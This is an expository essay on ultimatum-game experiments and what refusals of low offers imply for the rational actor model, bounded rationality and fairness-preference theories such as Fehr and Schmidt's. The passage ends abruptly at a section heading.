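Refusal rates differ a good deal between groups, which matters to a proposer who wants to earn as much as possible. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students* compares farmers in Kenya with students in the United States, using data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. A proposer's expected share is the part of the pie she would keep, multiplied by the chance the responder accepts. If she offers a farmer 30 percent, she would keep 70 percent, and he accepts with probability 0.52, so her expected share is about 36 percent.

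| Share offered | Farmers who refuse | Proposer's expected share | Students who refuse | Proposer's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 40% | 54% |
| 20% | 90% | 8% | 35% | 52% |
| 30% | 48% | 36% | 15% | 60% |
| 40% | 4% | 58% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The most common offer was 40 percent among the farmers and 30 percent among the students, and in each group this was also the offer that earned proposers the most. A selfish proposer who could predict well what responders would accept would have offered the same. In most experiments the offer that earns the most is between 40 and 50 percent, so the students were unusually willing to accept low offers.

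A student who offered half gave up little, because the expected share stayed between 50 and 60 percent for every offer of 10 percent or more. A farmer had far more reason to be careful, because cutting his offer from 40 to 30 percent reduced his expected share by more than a third.

About a fifth of the students offered nothing. Every responder would have refused this, while an offer of 10 percent would have earned the proposer more than half the pie on average. Backward induction allows an offer of zero, but a selfish responder has no reason to accept one. Güth and Kocher remark that participants who reason by backward induction usually fail to reach agreement, because they do not realise that the other player may find the result unacceptable.

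Some responders refuse offers of more than half, which is rare in most places but was common in experiments in Papua New Guinea. CORE Econ suggests that these responders disliked inequality even when it favoured them, or did not want to be indebted for a large gift that would be hard to repay. A habit of holding out for more cannot explain such a refusal, and neither can a money aspiration, since an offer above half would satisfy almost any responder hoping for a fair share.

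### Larger sums of money

Roth and colleagues found no important difference between pies of 10 and 30 dollars in 1991, and Hoffman, McCabe and Smith found no significant difference between 10 and 100 dollars in 1996. These findings are evidence against the objection that nobody thinks hard about 10 dollars and that people can afford to refuse 2. To test the objection further, experimenters went to countries where their budgets would buy much larger incentives.

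*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron 1999) reports an experiment that Lisa Cameron ran in 1994 with students at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia. In it, 101 pairs played two rounds for real money, changing partners between rounds. In the first round, every pair bargained over 5,000 rupiah, or about 2.50 dollars. In the second, the amount stayed the same for 29 pairs, rose to 40,000 rupiah for 35, and rose to 200,000 for the other 37. The largest amount was worth nearly 100 dollars, three times what the average participant spent in a month. Cameron used the 29 pairs whose amount did not change to separate the effect of the money from the effect of having played before.

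Proposers did not offer a smaller share when the stakes were higher. In the second round they offered 40 percent on average when the pie was small, 45 percent when it was 40,000 rupiah and 42 percent when it was 200,000. Responders accepted 69, 91 and 90 percent of these offers respectively. After allowing for the share each responder was offered, Cameron estimated that responders were 17 percentage points more likely to accept at the highest stake than at the lowest. The difference was barely significant, and a joint test of all three stakes found no significant difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Cameron had concluded that responders were just as willing to refuse when the stakes were high. One student turned down 41,000 rupiah, about what he spent in a month.

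Cameron also had 40 pairs play for imaginary money. Responders accepted only 47 percent of offers in the first round and 55 percent in the second, so a questionnaire about imaginary offers will probably exaggerate how often people refuse real ones. In both versions, she asked responders to write down what they would receive if they accepted. A few got it wrong, and she left them out of the acceptance rates, so the refusals she counted came from people who knew how much they were giving up.

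In *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, Slonim and Roth (1998) had players in Slovakia play ten rounds against different opponents, which provided many more decisions to compare. Each pair divided 60, 300 or 1,500 crowns, equal to about 2.5, 12.5 or 62.5 hours' wages. Over all ten rounds, responders refused 17.1 percent of offers at the lowest stake, 12.1 percent at the middle one and 8.8 percent at the highest. Even when offered nearly equal shares, of at least 45 percent but less than half, they refused about one offer in ten at the lowest stake and none at the highest.

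In the first round alone, Slonim and Roth found no significant effect of stakes. Responders refused 3 of 14 unequal offers at the lowest stake, 1 of 20 at the middle stake and 4 of 15 at the highest. But nobody at the lowest stake offered less than 30 percent. Proposers made five such offers at the two higher stakes, and responders refused four of them. An experimenter who compares overall refusal rates can therefore mistake a difference in offers for a difference in how responders behave.

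Low offers are scarce in ultimatum games, so Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed their game to encourage them. They worked in villages in India and made the largest pie a thousand times the smallest. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog post, summarizes the main results. As the pie grew, the share that proposers offered fell steadily, although the amount of money rose. Responders refused more than a quarter of offers when the pie was worth about a month's income, but one out of 24 when it was worth about a year's.

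Twenty-four offers are too few to show that refusals disappear. If responders refused such offers 10 percent of the time, about 29 percent of samples that size would contain at most one refusal. But the sample is large enough to show a real fall from the refusal rate at a month's income, because a true rate of 25 percent would produce so few refusals less than 1 percent of the time. The blog's author asks whether it was ethical to encourage poor villagers to make offers that could cost both players so much money.

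Güth and Kliemt point out that a responder can show his anger at little cost when the pie is small, which would explain why refusals become rarer at high stakes. A responder who turns down a fifth of a year's income gives up more than ten weeks' income. But people may also think harder when more money is at stake. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*, describe two theories of this kind. Vernon Smith and James Walker proposed that larger rewards make careful thought worth the effort, and a model by Gary Bolton and Arnaud DeBruyn implies that people make fewer mistakes as stakes rise.

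Both explanations fit the fall in refusals, but the remaining refusals are harder to explain as carelessness. A month's income should be enough to make most people think about a choice between some money and none, yet the Indian villagers still refused more than a quarter of the offers at that level.

A larger pie gives proposers reason to offer a smaller share if they expect responders to become less demanding, but it also gives them more to lose from a refusal. Cameron suggests that growing caution may explain why her proposers did not offer smaller shares. These opposing incentives may also help explain the mixed results that Karagözoğlu and Urhan found across the literature. Some experimenters detected an effect when they raised the stakes from $1 to $6, while others detected none between $10 and $100.

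### Differences between countries and small societies

Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the game in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo and published the results in 1991. Proposers in Israel and Japan asked for significantly more than proposers in Slovenia and the United States. As Eyal Winter explains in the article by van Damme and colleagues, responders were more willing to accept low offers in the countries where proposers made them. This suggests that the Israeli and Japanese players were not simply tougher bargainers, who should also have refused low offers. In each country, the most common offer was the one that would earn a proposer the most, given how responders there behaved.

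Winter concludes that standards of fairness are equilibria. A society can settle on any of the game's many Nash equilibria, and each person then does well by following the local custom. This explains why a selfish proposer would offer 40 percent in one place and 50 percent in another. It explains less well why a responder would reject a low offer, since accepting any positive offer would still earn the responder more money.

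Joseph Henrich found a much larger difference among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent, whereas an American comparison group offered more than 40 percent on average. Machiguenga responders accepted almost every offer. In interviews and questionnaires, they attributed both their role in the game and the amount they were offered to luck. A responder who sees a small offer as bad luck has no reason to punish the proposer for it, while Western responders tend to feel entitled to part of the money.

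Of the groups described here, the Machiguenga responders come closest to homo economicus, but their proposers fit the model less well. A proposer who cared only about money and knew that responders would accept anything would offer next to nothing. Those who offered 15 or 26 percent may have wanted to give something away, or may have been unsure how the other person would react.

Henrich and colleagues later extended the comparison to 15 small-scale societies, in studies from 2001 and 2005. Average offers ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga to 57 percent among the Lamalera of Indonesia. Fear of rejection can explain an average above half only if many Lamalera responders would reject an equal split, or if proposers wrongly think they would. Otherwise the proposers gave away more than they needed to, which a person who cares only about money would not do.

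Such comparisons are weak evidence about whole nations. The Kenyan farmers in the table above refused more low offers than the American students, but CORE Econ notes that people in rural Missouri refused even more than the Kenyans, and that almost every proposer there offered half. Occupation and local custom may matter as much as country. Different customs can also reverse the difference between men and women. Gong and Yang compared two Chinese villages, one of the matrilineal Mosuo and one of the patriarchal Yi. Yi women demanded more than Yi men and earned the least of the four groups, while Mosuo women demanded less than Mosuo men and earned the most. Winter links this to practice, since Mosuo women are responsible for sharing out resources in large families and know what happens when they do it unfairly.

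### Players who earn their roles

In the standard experiment, the experimenter provides the money and randomly chooses who proposes. Neither player has done anything to deserve a larger share, so an equal split is the obvious fair division. If players had earned their positions, they might think differently about what is fair.

Güth and Reinhard Tietz tested this in the mid-1980s by auctioning the two roles. According to Güth and Kocher, people paid about twice as much to be a proposer as to be a responder. Hardly any proposers then offered half. Offers clustered around a third of the pie, so the shares roughly matched the two-to-one ratio of what the players had paid. Homo economicus would have ignored those payments, because the money was gone whether or not the responder accepted. The players seem to have replaced equal division with another idea of fairness, in which people receive in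 proportion to what they put in.

The auction may also have selected proposers who planned to demand more, since someone who plans to demand two thirds of the pie will bid more for the right to propose. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues avoided this problem in 1996 by giving the proposer's role to whoever scored better in a quiz. Equal splits became less common here too, which suggests that people who win the role feel entitled to more. Proposers in these experiments still made sizable offers, so windfall money helps explain why half is the most common offer, but not why proposers rarely try to keep nearly everything.

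### What one round can and cannot separate

A single anonymous round removes several good reasons for refusing money. The responder cannot earn a reputation for toughness, win a better offer or benefit later from teaching the proposer a lesson. The experimenter can also change one feature at a time, such as the sum being divided or how players get their roles, and see whether the refusal rate changes.

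The main practical weakness is that proposers seldom make very low offers, so estimates of how often responders refuse them rest on few cases. Many experimenters therefore ask each responder in advance for the smallest offer he would accept. This gets an answer from everyone, but it assumes that a person who accepts one offer would accept any larger one, which is false for the people in Papua New Guinea who refused offers of more than half. The responder also names his minimum before he sees an offer that might make him angry. Andersen and colleagues got real low offers by encouraging proposers to make them, but a responder who realises this may blame the proposer less.

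A single offer or refusal also does not show why the player made it. To distinguish a generous proposer from one who fears refusal, experimenters have to remove the responder's right to refuse, as in the dictator game. To distinguish a responder who objects to unfair treatment from one who holds out for more by habit, they can have a computer choose the offers, so there is nobody to punish, or let people play often enough to learn that refusing does not bring a better offer.

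## What a rejected offer refutes and what it leaves standing

People conclude that responders who refuse offers are not homo economicus and that they are boundedly rational. The experiments establish the first conclusion, but they establish the second only if we add an assumption about what the responder wanted, which is often what is in dispute.

### From refusals to the falsity of homo economicus

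Suppose a responder turns down 2 dollars out of 10 in a single anonymous round. The first argument goes like this:

1. Accepting would bring him 2 dollars, and refusing brings him nothing, now or later.
2. Homo economicus would know this, because he holds sound beliefs.
3. Homo economicus prefers more money for himself to less, cares about nothing else and picks the option he prefers. So he would accept.
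4. The responder refused.
5. Therefore he is not homo economicus.

The reasoning is valid, and only the first premise leaves much room for doubt. A responder might gain later from refusing if the proposer were a classmate who would then treat him with more respect. Experimenters keep the players anonymous to prevent this. A misreading of the rules would not reconcile a refusal with the rational actor model, because homo economicus does not misread rules. Cameron also still found refusals after leaving out the few responders who got their own payoff wrong.

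The conclusion is fairly narrow, because a responder who accepts 4 dollars has done what homo economicus would do, and so has a selfish proposer who offers 4 because she fears a refusal. The argument also leaves open which of the four assumptions behind homo economicus is wrong. Guala, in *Esperimenti paradigmatici*, treats this as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem in the philosophy of science. When a prediction derived from several assumptions fails, scientists know that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one.

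### The missing premise in the step to bounded rationality

The second argument starts where the first one ends:

1. The responder is not homo economicus.
2. He wanted only money for himself.
3. So he had false beliefs, or failed to pick the option that served him best.
4. Therefore he is boundedly rational.

The second premise often goes unstated. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) left it out. They had language models play the game and interpreted an average offer of 41 out of 100 and refusals of low offers as a sign of human-like bounded rationality.

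Rejecting an offer is a mistake only if the responder cares about nothing but money. He may prefer getting nothing to accepting an insulting share. In that case he is maximising when he refuses, because he knows what he is giving up, his preferences are consistent, and he takes the option he likes better. Even if he does want only money, showing that he made a mistake does not explain how someone with limited powers chooses. A satisficer who wants only money lowers his aspiration level until he accepts, so anyone who explains the refusal by bounded rationality has to describe some other procedure that leads to it.

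In his part of the article he wrote with colleagues, van Damme separates ends from means and asks whether the means suit the ends. Nobody can answer that without knowing the ends. For example, driving north is a mistake only if the driver wants to go south. Van Damme reports that Güth has said the ultimatum game proves game theory wrong. Van Damme disagrees, although he thinks game theory may well be faulty for other reasons.

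Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, shows how much goes into the standard prediction by shrinking the game. The proposer can offer an equal split, which takes effect at once, or a 90/10 split, which the responder may accept or reject. Early experimenters expected her to offer 90/10 and him to accept. That prediction rests on five hypotheses:

1. The responder would rather accept the 90/10 split than reject it.
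2. He acts on his preferences.
3. The proposer knows that the first two hypotheses hold, or thinks it likely enough.
4. She prefers an accepted 90/10 split to an equal split.
5. She acts on her knowledge and preferences.

Weibull thinks hypotheses 2 and 5 look harmless here, though they would fail in chess, where nobody can find the best move in every position. He blames hypothesis 1, which concerns what the responder wants.

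The small game can end in an equal split, an accepted 90/10 split or a rejection, so each player has six possible rankings without ties, and the two players together have 36 combinations. Suppose the responder likes the equal split best, then rejection, then accepting 10. The proposer likes an accepted 90/10 split best, then the equal split, then rejection. If she knows his ranking, she offers the equal split because he would reject 90/10. An experimenter who assumed that both players were selfish would count her offer as evidence against subgame-perfect equilibrium, when it is evidence for it. The equal split is the subgame-perfect outcome for 18 of the 36 combinations because, whatever the responder would do with the lopsided offer, half of the proposer's possible rankings put the equal split above the result.

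An actual refusal is a subgame-perfect outcome only if the proposer would rather have her lopsided offer refused than split the money equally, and hardly anybody would. So when a responder refuses, he need not have made any error, and the proposer has probably either misjudged him or gambled that he would accept. Either way, she did not know his preferences accurately, and Weibull points out that a subgame-perfect prediction depends on such knowledge.

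Preferences about the final split alone do not quite explain responders' choices as rational, though. Van Damme notes that responders accept a 9–1 split more readily if it came about by chance or if the rules forced the proposer to make an unfair offer. A responder who cared only about the final split would accept it just as readily when the proposer chose it over a fairer one. Weibull accounts for this by defining preferences over the whole course of play, including what the proposer could have offered instead.

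This complicates backward induction, in which game theorists usually solve the responder's decision as if it stood alone. Weibull guesses that if people simply had to choose between 10 dollars for themselves with 90 for a passive stranger, and nothing for either, most would take the 10 dollars. Yet many refuse the same split from a proposer who could have offered half. The analyst therefore has to determine the players' preferences for the complete game before working backwards through it.

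### Simon on goals and auxiliary assumptions

Simon's own account of rationality does not support inferring bounded rationality directly from a refusal either. In *Human Nature in Politics* (1985), Simon explained that working out the substantively rational choice requires knowing the person's goals and the objective situation. Working out the boundedly rational choice requires knowing the person's goals, what information they have, how they picture the situation and how well they can draw inferences. Since both require knowing the goals, someone who explains a refusal by bounded rationality still has to specify what the responder wanted.

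Simon also held that economists give maximisation too much credit for their explanations. In *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986), he wrote that maximisation "supplies only a small part of the premises in economic reasoning", and often not the essential part. The rest are auxiliary assumptions about what people want, believe and expect. His best illustration, from the 1985 article, is the business cycle. Keynes's theory has a great deal in common with that of Robert Lucas, a much more orthodox economist, and in both a mistake produces the cycle. In Keynes's theory, workers mistake a rise in their money wage for a rise in what it will buy, while in Lucas's, businessmen mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own industry.

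The ultimatum game fits this description well. If we assume the responder maximises and wants only money, we predict he will accept 2 dollars. If we assume instead that he maximises and hates being insulted, we may predict he will refuse. Both predictions assume maximisation, so they differ only because of the auxiliary assumption about what he wants. Simon concluded that economists need evidence about people's goals and beliefs, and that they mostly lacked it. Those who would replace maximisation with a rule of thumb need such evidence too.

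### Whether the rational actor model rules anything out

Once the rational actor model allows any preference, it can explain an accepted offer as easily as a rejected one, which revives the complaint that the model is empty.

One reply is that preferences have to be consistent. Suppose a man refuses 2 dollars when the proposer would keep 8, but accepts 1 dollar when the proposer would keep 2. He prefers the 2–1 split to both getting nothing, and prefers both getting nothing to the 8–2 split. Given a choice between the two splits, he should therefore take 2–1. If he takes 8–2, his choices form a cycle, and no utility function over the splits can fit them.

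A defender of the rational actor model can answer even this by arguing that choosing 8–2 for oneself is different from having a proposer impose it, and that preferences over the whole course of play can reflect that difference. That is reasonable in this case. But each new distinction makes it harder for any behaviour to count as inconsistent, so consistency is a weak restriction on someone who is free to redescribe the outcomes.

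The stronger restriction is that a preference must also apply in other games. Güth and Kliemt want economists to stop explaining behaviour by maximisation, but they offer a fair test of a new motive, which is whether it explains more than the result that led someone to propose it. It would be useless, for example, to claim that people maximise their income except in the one experiment where they do not. They grant that inequality aversion passes this test, since it applies to proposers and responders and to several games, but they want independent evidence that people have the motive.

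A simple version of such a preference shows how it can fail. Suppose a responder takes his own dollars, subtracts a fixed fraction k of the gap between his share and the proposer's, and refuses if the result is negative. If he refuses 2 dollars out of 10, where the gap is 6, k must be more than 1/3. If he accepts 3 dollars, where the gap is 4, k is at most 3/4. When the pie becomes a thousand times larger, his share and the gap both grow a thousandfold, so he must still refuse a fifth of it. But the Indian villagers who played for up to a year's income refused much less often as the pie grew, even though proposers offered smaller shares. A fixed k is hard to reconcile with that result. Economists can repair the formula, for instance by letting the dislike of a gap grow more slowly than the gap itself, but then they have to test the new formula on other evidence.

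The complaint would succeed if a player's payoffs were defined by his choices. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that defining them this way is conceptually impossible in game theory. The ultimatum game illustrates part of the difficulty. A responder who faces a 90/10 offer can't choose the equal split, so his decision doesn't reveal how he ranks it. Weibull suggests asking players which course of play they would prefer, regardless of whose moves would produce it. The experimenter then tells them how the others answered and asks again, to find out whether anyone's preferences depend on other people's.

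Measuring a responder's preferences independently is hard. If the players will face each other afterwards, a responder who would accept anything has a reason to pose as someone who refuses low offers, so the experimenter has to remove that incentive before trusting the answers. Simon thought independent measurement of a person's utility function was completely infeasible in practice, and he added that when experimenters tried, people generally turned out not to have a consistent one. If he was right about the inconsistency, the rational actor model is false rather than empty.

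Guala (2005), in *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, similarly denies that game theory is a tautology or that theorists can absorb every anomaly by adjusting preferences. In his view, the standard ultimatum results had not refuted the theory, but experiments around 2000 did. Hausman, in *Constructing Experimental Games*, doubts that laboratory experiments can test the theory so conclusively. He concludes that game theory is hard to test and much less informative about strategic situations than it appears.

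### The "as if" defence

In 1953 Milton Friedman offered economists another defence, that it does not matter whether people really maximise so long as they behave as if they did. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), quotes Friedman's standard that a theory is realistic enough if it "yields predictions that are good enough for the purpose in hand".

If models are judged by their predictions, homo economicus fails in the ultimatum game. A rational actor model with social preferences may still pass, since responders perhaps act as if they weighed money against indignation, whatever actually goes on in their heads.

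Güth and Kliemt reply that a perfect fit would itself be astonishing and would need explaining. If people do not consciously maximise, something else must make them look as if they did. They quote Joseph Schumpeter, who defended the fiction of rational conduct because it comes close to the truth "if things have time to hammer logic into men". Schumpeter thought that a peasant sells his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sells shares because countless earlier sales have shaped what peasants do. Strangers who meet once in a laboratory have no such history with the game, although their choice is also much simpler than pricing a calf.

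Simon attacked Friedman's own example, the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. The law works well only where air resistance is small, so its success does not show that unrealistic assumptions are harmless. Bargaining experiments offer a parallel. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in four countries, they also set up a market in which several buyers competed for one seller's good. If players reason selfishly, one side should get nearly everything in both games, but Guala reports that this happened only in the market. A buyer who wants an equal split cannot get one there, because a rival will outbid him. Competition may therefore make him act as if he were selfish, whether or not he is.

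We can also infer little about how people reason from a good fit. Simon cites Gary Becker's 1962 observation that people following many different rules, some of them irrational, would buy less of a good when its price rises, because they can afford less. Falling demand is therefore weak evidence that consumers maximise. Similarly, a man might refuse 2 dollars because he minds the insult or because he is holding out for more from habit. Only the habitual refuser should stop once he understands the game, so even an economist who cares only about predictions needs to know the reason for the refusal.

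Friedman implied that no one could test assumptions about rationality directly. Simon answered that "we do have microscopes", meaning that researchers can watch people make decisions, even second by second. Güth and Kliemt go further and want economists to abandon maximisation as their basic explanation even before they have a replacement. That seems to give up too much for now. Güth and Kliemt themselves admit that bounded rationality lacks specificity and sometimes even empirical content, while a maximising theory with a stated preference at least makes predictions that can turn out wrong.

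### From a test of theory to a measuring device

Guala thinks the ultimatum game was never a good test of the theory of rational play. The theory predicts how people will act if they have certain preferences and beliefs. A strict experimenter would first measure what people want in situations without an opponent, and then see whether they act on those preferences in a game. Most experimenters, including the early users of the ultimatum game, have instead assumed the preferences.

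Güth chose the game for its simplicity, which makes confusion unlikely to distort the data. Guala thinks this simplicity also makes the game good at revealing unusual preferences. He adds that nobody seriously doubts that the players' actions follow from their preferences and beliefs. This is plausible for most players, but it is also an assumption, the mirror image of the one missing from the argument for bounded rationality. We can infer from a refusal that the responder wanted something besides money only if we assume that he understood his situation and acted on that understanding.

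Experimenters gradually changed how they used the game. At first they varied its design to see whether the refusals would go away, but the refusals persisted. According to Guala, the four-country study of 1991 was the first to use the game as a measuring instrument, though it was still testing a theory as well. Joseph Henrich's 2000 report on the Machiguenga surprised people only because refusals had by then become the normal result. In the early 1980s, the same findings would have looked like modest support for the rational actor model.

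Guala compares the game in its later role to a thermometer. People measured temperature long before they understood heat, and for that they needed an instrument that worked the same way everywhere. Likewise, a researcher who runs the same ultimatum game in different societies can attribute different results to the people rather than the design. To find out why responders refuse offers, a researcher instead needs a design she can alter one feature at a time.

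The behaviour observed in a bargaining game can have many causes. Guala describes a study by the anthropologist John Patton of two neighbouring peoples in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Achuar were more generous than the Quichua, but almost all of the difference came from a small elite of Achuar leaders who use generosity to hold political coalitions together. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, Frank Marlowe found surprisingly little sharing in an otherwise egalitarian society. The proposed explanation is that Hadza norms require people to share large game, which everyone can see, but tolerate stinginess with things that are easy to hide, such as money. In both cases, the anthropologists had to know the society to explain how people played.

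### Four explanations of a refusal

A refusal in a one-round game can have at least four causes. The responder may care about something besides money and pursue it well. In the other three cases he wants only money. He may apply a rule or an aspiration that serves him in ordinary bargaining but does not fit this game. He may learn slowly, trying out responses and changing them only as he sees what they earn. Or he may reason badly about the game itself, for instance by thinking that the money will be divided again if he refuses. Unlike a responder who misapplies a rule, one who reasons badly probably can't describe the game correctly if asked.

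No single observation distinguishes all four explanations. Refusals that fade with practice fit each of the last three, and a group may include responders of every kind, so experimenters need to track individuals as well as averages. The table shows what each explanation predicts for one responder who has just refused a low offer.

| Explanation | After a reminder that no better offer can follow | Over many rounds with new partners | When a computer picks the split | Other signs |
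|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual preferences pursued well | Keeps refusing | Keeps refusing | Refuses less if he minds unfair treatment; just as often if he minds inequality | The same preferences predict his choices in other games |
| A rule or aspiration misapplied | Refuses less | Refuses less once he notices that the rule does not fit | Refuses as often if the game still feels like haggling | Refuses more when the setting resembles everyday bargaining |
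| Slow learning | Changes little | Refuses a little less each time it costs him money | Refuses as often | Adjusts faster when he can see what accepting would have earned |
| Faulty reasoning | Stops if the reminder corrects his mistake | Refuses less only if he discovers the mistake | Refuses as often | Gets questions about the payoffs wrong, and may refuse good offers too |

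## Experiments that test whether fairness preferences explain rejections

In the 1990s, economists built mathematical models in which responders want something besides money. They still assumed that people have consistent preferences and maximise, and dropped only the assumption of material self-interest. Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed one of the most influential of these models in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, and said they were not relaxing the assumption of rationality. Their model predicts which offers a given person will refuse, so experimenters can test it by changing who makes the offer, what else the proposer could have offered, and how much money the proposer loses if the offer is refused.

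### Fehr and Schmidt's utility function

Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people are inequity averse, meaning that they dislike having less than others and also dislike, usually less strongly, having more. If a person gets x dollars and the other player gets y, her utility is

U = x − a(y − x) when she is behind, and

U = x − b(x − y) when she is ahead.

The weight on being behind, a, is at least 0. The weight on being ahead, b, is also at least 0, but it is less than 1 and no greater than a. A player with b = 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because giving it away costs her 1 dollar but narrows the gap by 2 dollars, which is worth 1 dollar to her. A player whose weights are both 0 cares only about her own payoff, as homo economicus does.

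To find the minimum acceptable offer, let the pie be 1 and the responder's share be s, which is less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the gap between them is 1 − 2s. If the responder refuses, both get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts when

s − a(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which is the same as s ≥ a/(1 + 2a).

With a = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5/2, or a quarter of the pie. With a = 1, it is a third. Out of 10 dollars, both responders refuse 2, but only the one with a = 0.5 accepts 3. The threshold stays below half however large a becomes, and the model predicts that nobody refuses an offer of more than half. The responders in Papua New Guinea who refused such offers do not fit the model.

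Fehr and Schmidt matched the model to earlier ultimatum results by supposing that the population contains four types of responder.

| Weight on being behind (a) | Minimum acceptable share | Gives up $1 if this costs the proposer at least | Assumed share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never gives up money | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1/4 | $3 | 30% |
| 1 | 1/3 | $2 | 30% |
| 4 | 4/9 | $1.25 | 10% |

A selfish proposer who knew these proportions would offer a third of the pie. Nine responders in ten would accept, so she would get 60 percent on average, compared with 45 percent if she offered a quarter and about 56 percent if she offered four ninths.

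Fehr and Schmidt chose the proportions of people with different degrees of inequity aversion to fit ultimatum games, so their model should be tested on other games with the same proportions. In 1997, Güth and two colleagues ran a game in which one proposer faced five responders, and chance decided which of those who accepted got the money. A responder cannot bring about equality by refusing if someone else is going to accept, so even a very inequity-averse one may as well accept too. If 30 percent of people will accept any offer, a group of five has an 83 percent chance of including at least one such person. By the fifth and last round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Purely self-interested responders would behave this way too, but they would not refuse a fifth of the pie in a game with only one responder, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's model allows for both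 the acceptance and the refusal.

It does worse when the stakes change, because its threshold is a fixed share of the pie, but the Indian villagers became more willing to accept a small share as the pie grew.

### Relative shares and kindness

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels's 2000 model assumes that a person cares about her own money and her share of the total, and likes an equal share best. With two players, this leads to refusals for much the same reason as in Fehr and Schmidt's model. In larger groups, Bolton and Ockenfels assume that people compare themselves with the group's average, while Fehr and Schmidt assume they compare themselves with each of the others. The models also differ on how stakes affect refusals. Cooper and Kagel (2013) point out in *Other-Regarding Preferences* that Bolton and Ockenfels's model predicts refusals will largely vanish once the pie is big enough, because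 even a small share is then a lot of money.

Matthew Rabin had taken a different approach in 1993, by assuming that people care about what others intend. As Rotemberg (2006) explains in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rabin takes the equitable amount to be halfway between the most and the least that one player could have given the other, and measures kindness by how far the amount given is above or below it. If a proposer could have given anything from 0 to 10 dollars, an offer of 2 is unkind by 3 dollars. A player's utility is his own money plus the product of his own kindness and the kindness he expects from the other player. Unkindness counts as negative kindness, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a player who expects unkindness gains utility from being unkind in return.

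Rabin's model is harder to use because the analyst must specify what each player believes about the other's beliefs. It also covers only games between two players who choose without seeing each other's moves. Fehr and Schmidt agreed that intentions matter but left them out to keep their model simple. Rotemberg notes that when other economists extended Rabin's idea to the ultimatum game, they could predict equal splits only by assuming that players cared about nothing except returning kindness and unkindness.

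### Taking away the right to refuse

*Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) separated generosity from fear of rejection by having some people play the ultimatum game and others the dictator game, in which the recipient must accept any offer. When people played for real money, offers in the two games differed significantly, even when the amount to be divided was doubled. About half the proposers offered an equal split in the ultimatum game, compared with about a fifth in the dictator game. The paper concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

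Fear of refusal therefore seems to account for many equal offers, although not for all the generosity. According to Fehr and Schmidt's summary, about 20 percent of the dictators gave nothing, 20 percent gave half and the other 60 percent something in between. Those 60 percent are hard to explain with the formula. Each dollar a dictator gives away costs her 1 and narrows her lead by 2, so it changes her utility by 2b − 1. She should therefore keep giving until the shares are equal if b is above 0.5, and give nothing if it is below 0.5. Only a dictator with b at exactly 0.5 could be content to stop partway.

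Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that the data refute this prediction. They suggest changing the model so that each extra dollar of a person's lead bothers her more when the lead is large. A dictator might then give away 2 dollars out of 10 and tolerate the remaining gap. Rotemberg objects that this does not explain why equal splits are so much more common in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because in Fehr and Schmidt's model only people with b of at least 0.5 offer exactly half in either game. His objection depends on proposers being able to offer slightly less than half without fear of rejection. If offers must be in whole dollars and some responders reject 4 dollars out of 10, a selfish proposer may offer 5 to avoid being rejected.

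Dictators' gifts are good evidence that many people have social preferences, but weak evidence about responders. A person who likes to share when she is ahead may not be willing to pay to stop someone else from getting ahead of her.

### The same offer from a different source

If responders care only about how the money ends up, who or what chose the split should not affect which offers they reject. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 by telling different groups of responders that their offer would come from a computer choosing at random, a third person with nothing to gain, or an ordinary proposer. Everyone stated a minimum acceptable offer before finding out which role they would play.

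Cooper and Kagel report that responders were willing to accept significantly less from the computer than from an ordinary proposer. This contradicts the simplest reading of Fehr and Schmidt's model, in which a gap of 6 dollars is equally unpleasant however it arises. But responders demanded about as much when the third person chose the split as when the proposer did. This counts against the theory that responders punish greedy proposers, because the third person was not being greedy, and a rejection would have hurt a proposer who had not chosen the offer.

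Blount also ran a version in which people knew from the start that they would be responders and saw the distribution the offers would come from. More than 60 percent were willing to accept a dollar or less from ordinary proposers, up from just under 35 percent in the earlier version. They still demanded more from a person than from the computer. The size of the change suggests that a person's stated minimum depends partly on how the experimenter asks for it, not only on fixed preferences.

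A random draw by a computer also feels less like bargaining, so a responder who normally rejects low offers out of habit might accept one. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher avoided this problem in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) by having a human proposer make every offer. The offer was always 2 out of 10, but the experimenters varied the other split the proposer could have chosen. Responders rejected the offer more often when the proposer had passed up an equal split than when the only alternative would have left them with nothing.

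Weibull's preferences over the whole course of play can account for this, unlike preferences over only the final division. But a preference measured in one game may then not carry over to another game with the same payoffs, because the proposer's alternatives may differ.

Two other experiments suggest that dislike of inequality alone causes few refusals. In a 2001 study by Kagel and Wolfe, a third person received money if the responder refused, so refusing could create a new inequality. Rotemberg reports that the refusal rate did not depend significantly on how much the third person got. Gary Charness and Rabin (2002) let people choose between getting 20 units while someone else got 80, and both getting nothing. Almost everybody took the 20. Fehr and Schmidt's proportions imply that 70 percent should have preferred nothing, because the smallest share those people would accept is at least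 a quarter of the total. The result is close to Weibull's guess about people who simply choose between two divisions.

### Refusing money when the proposer keeps hers

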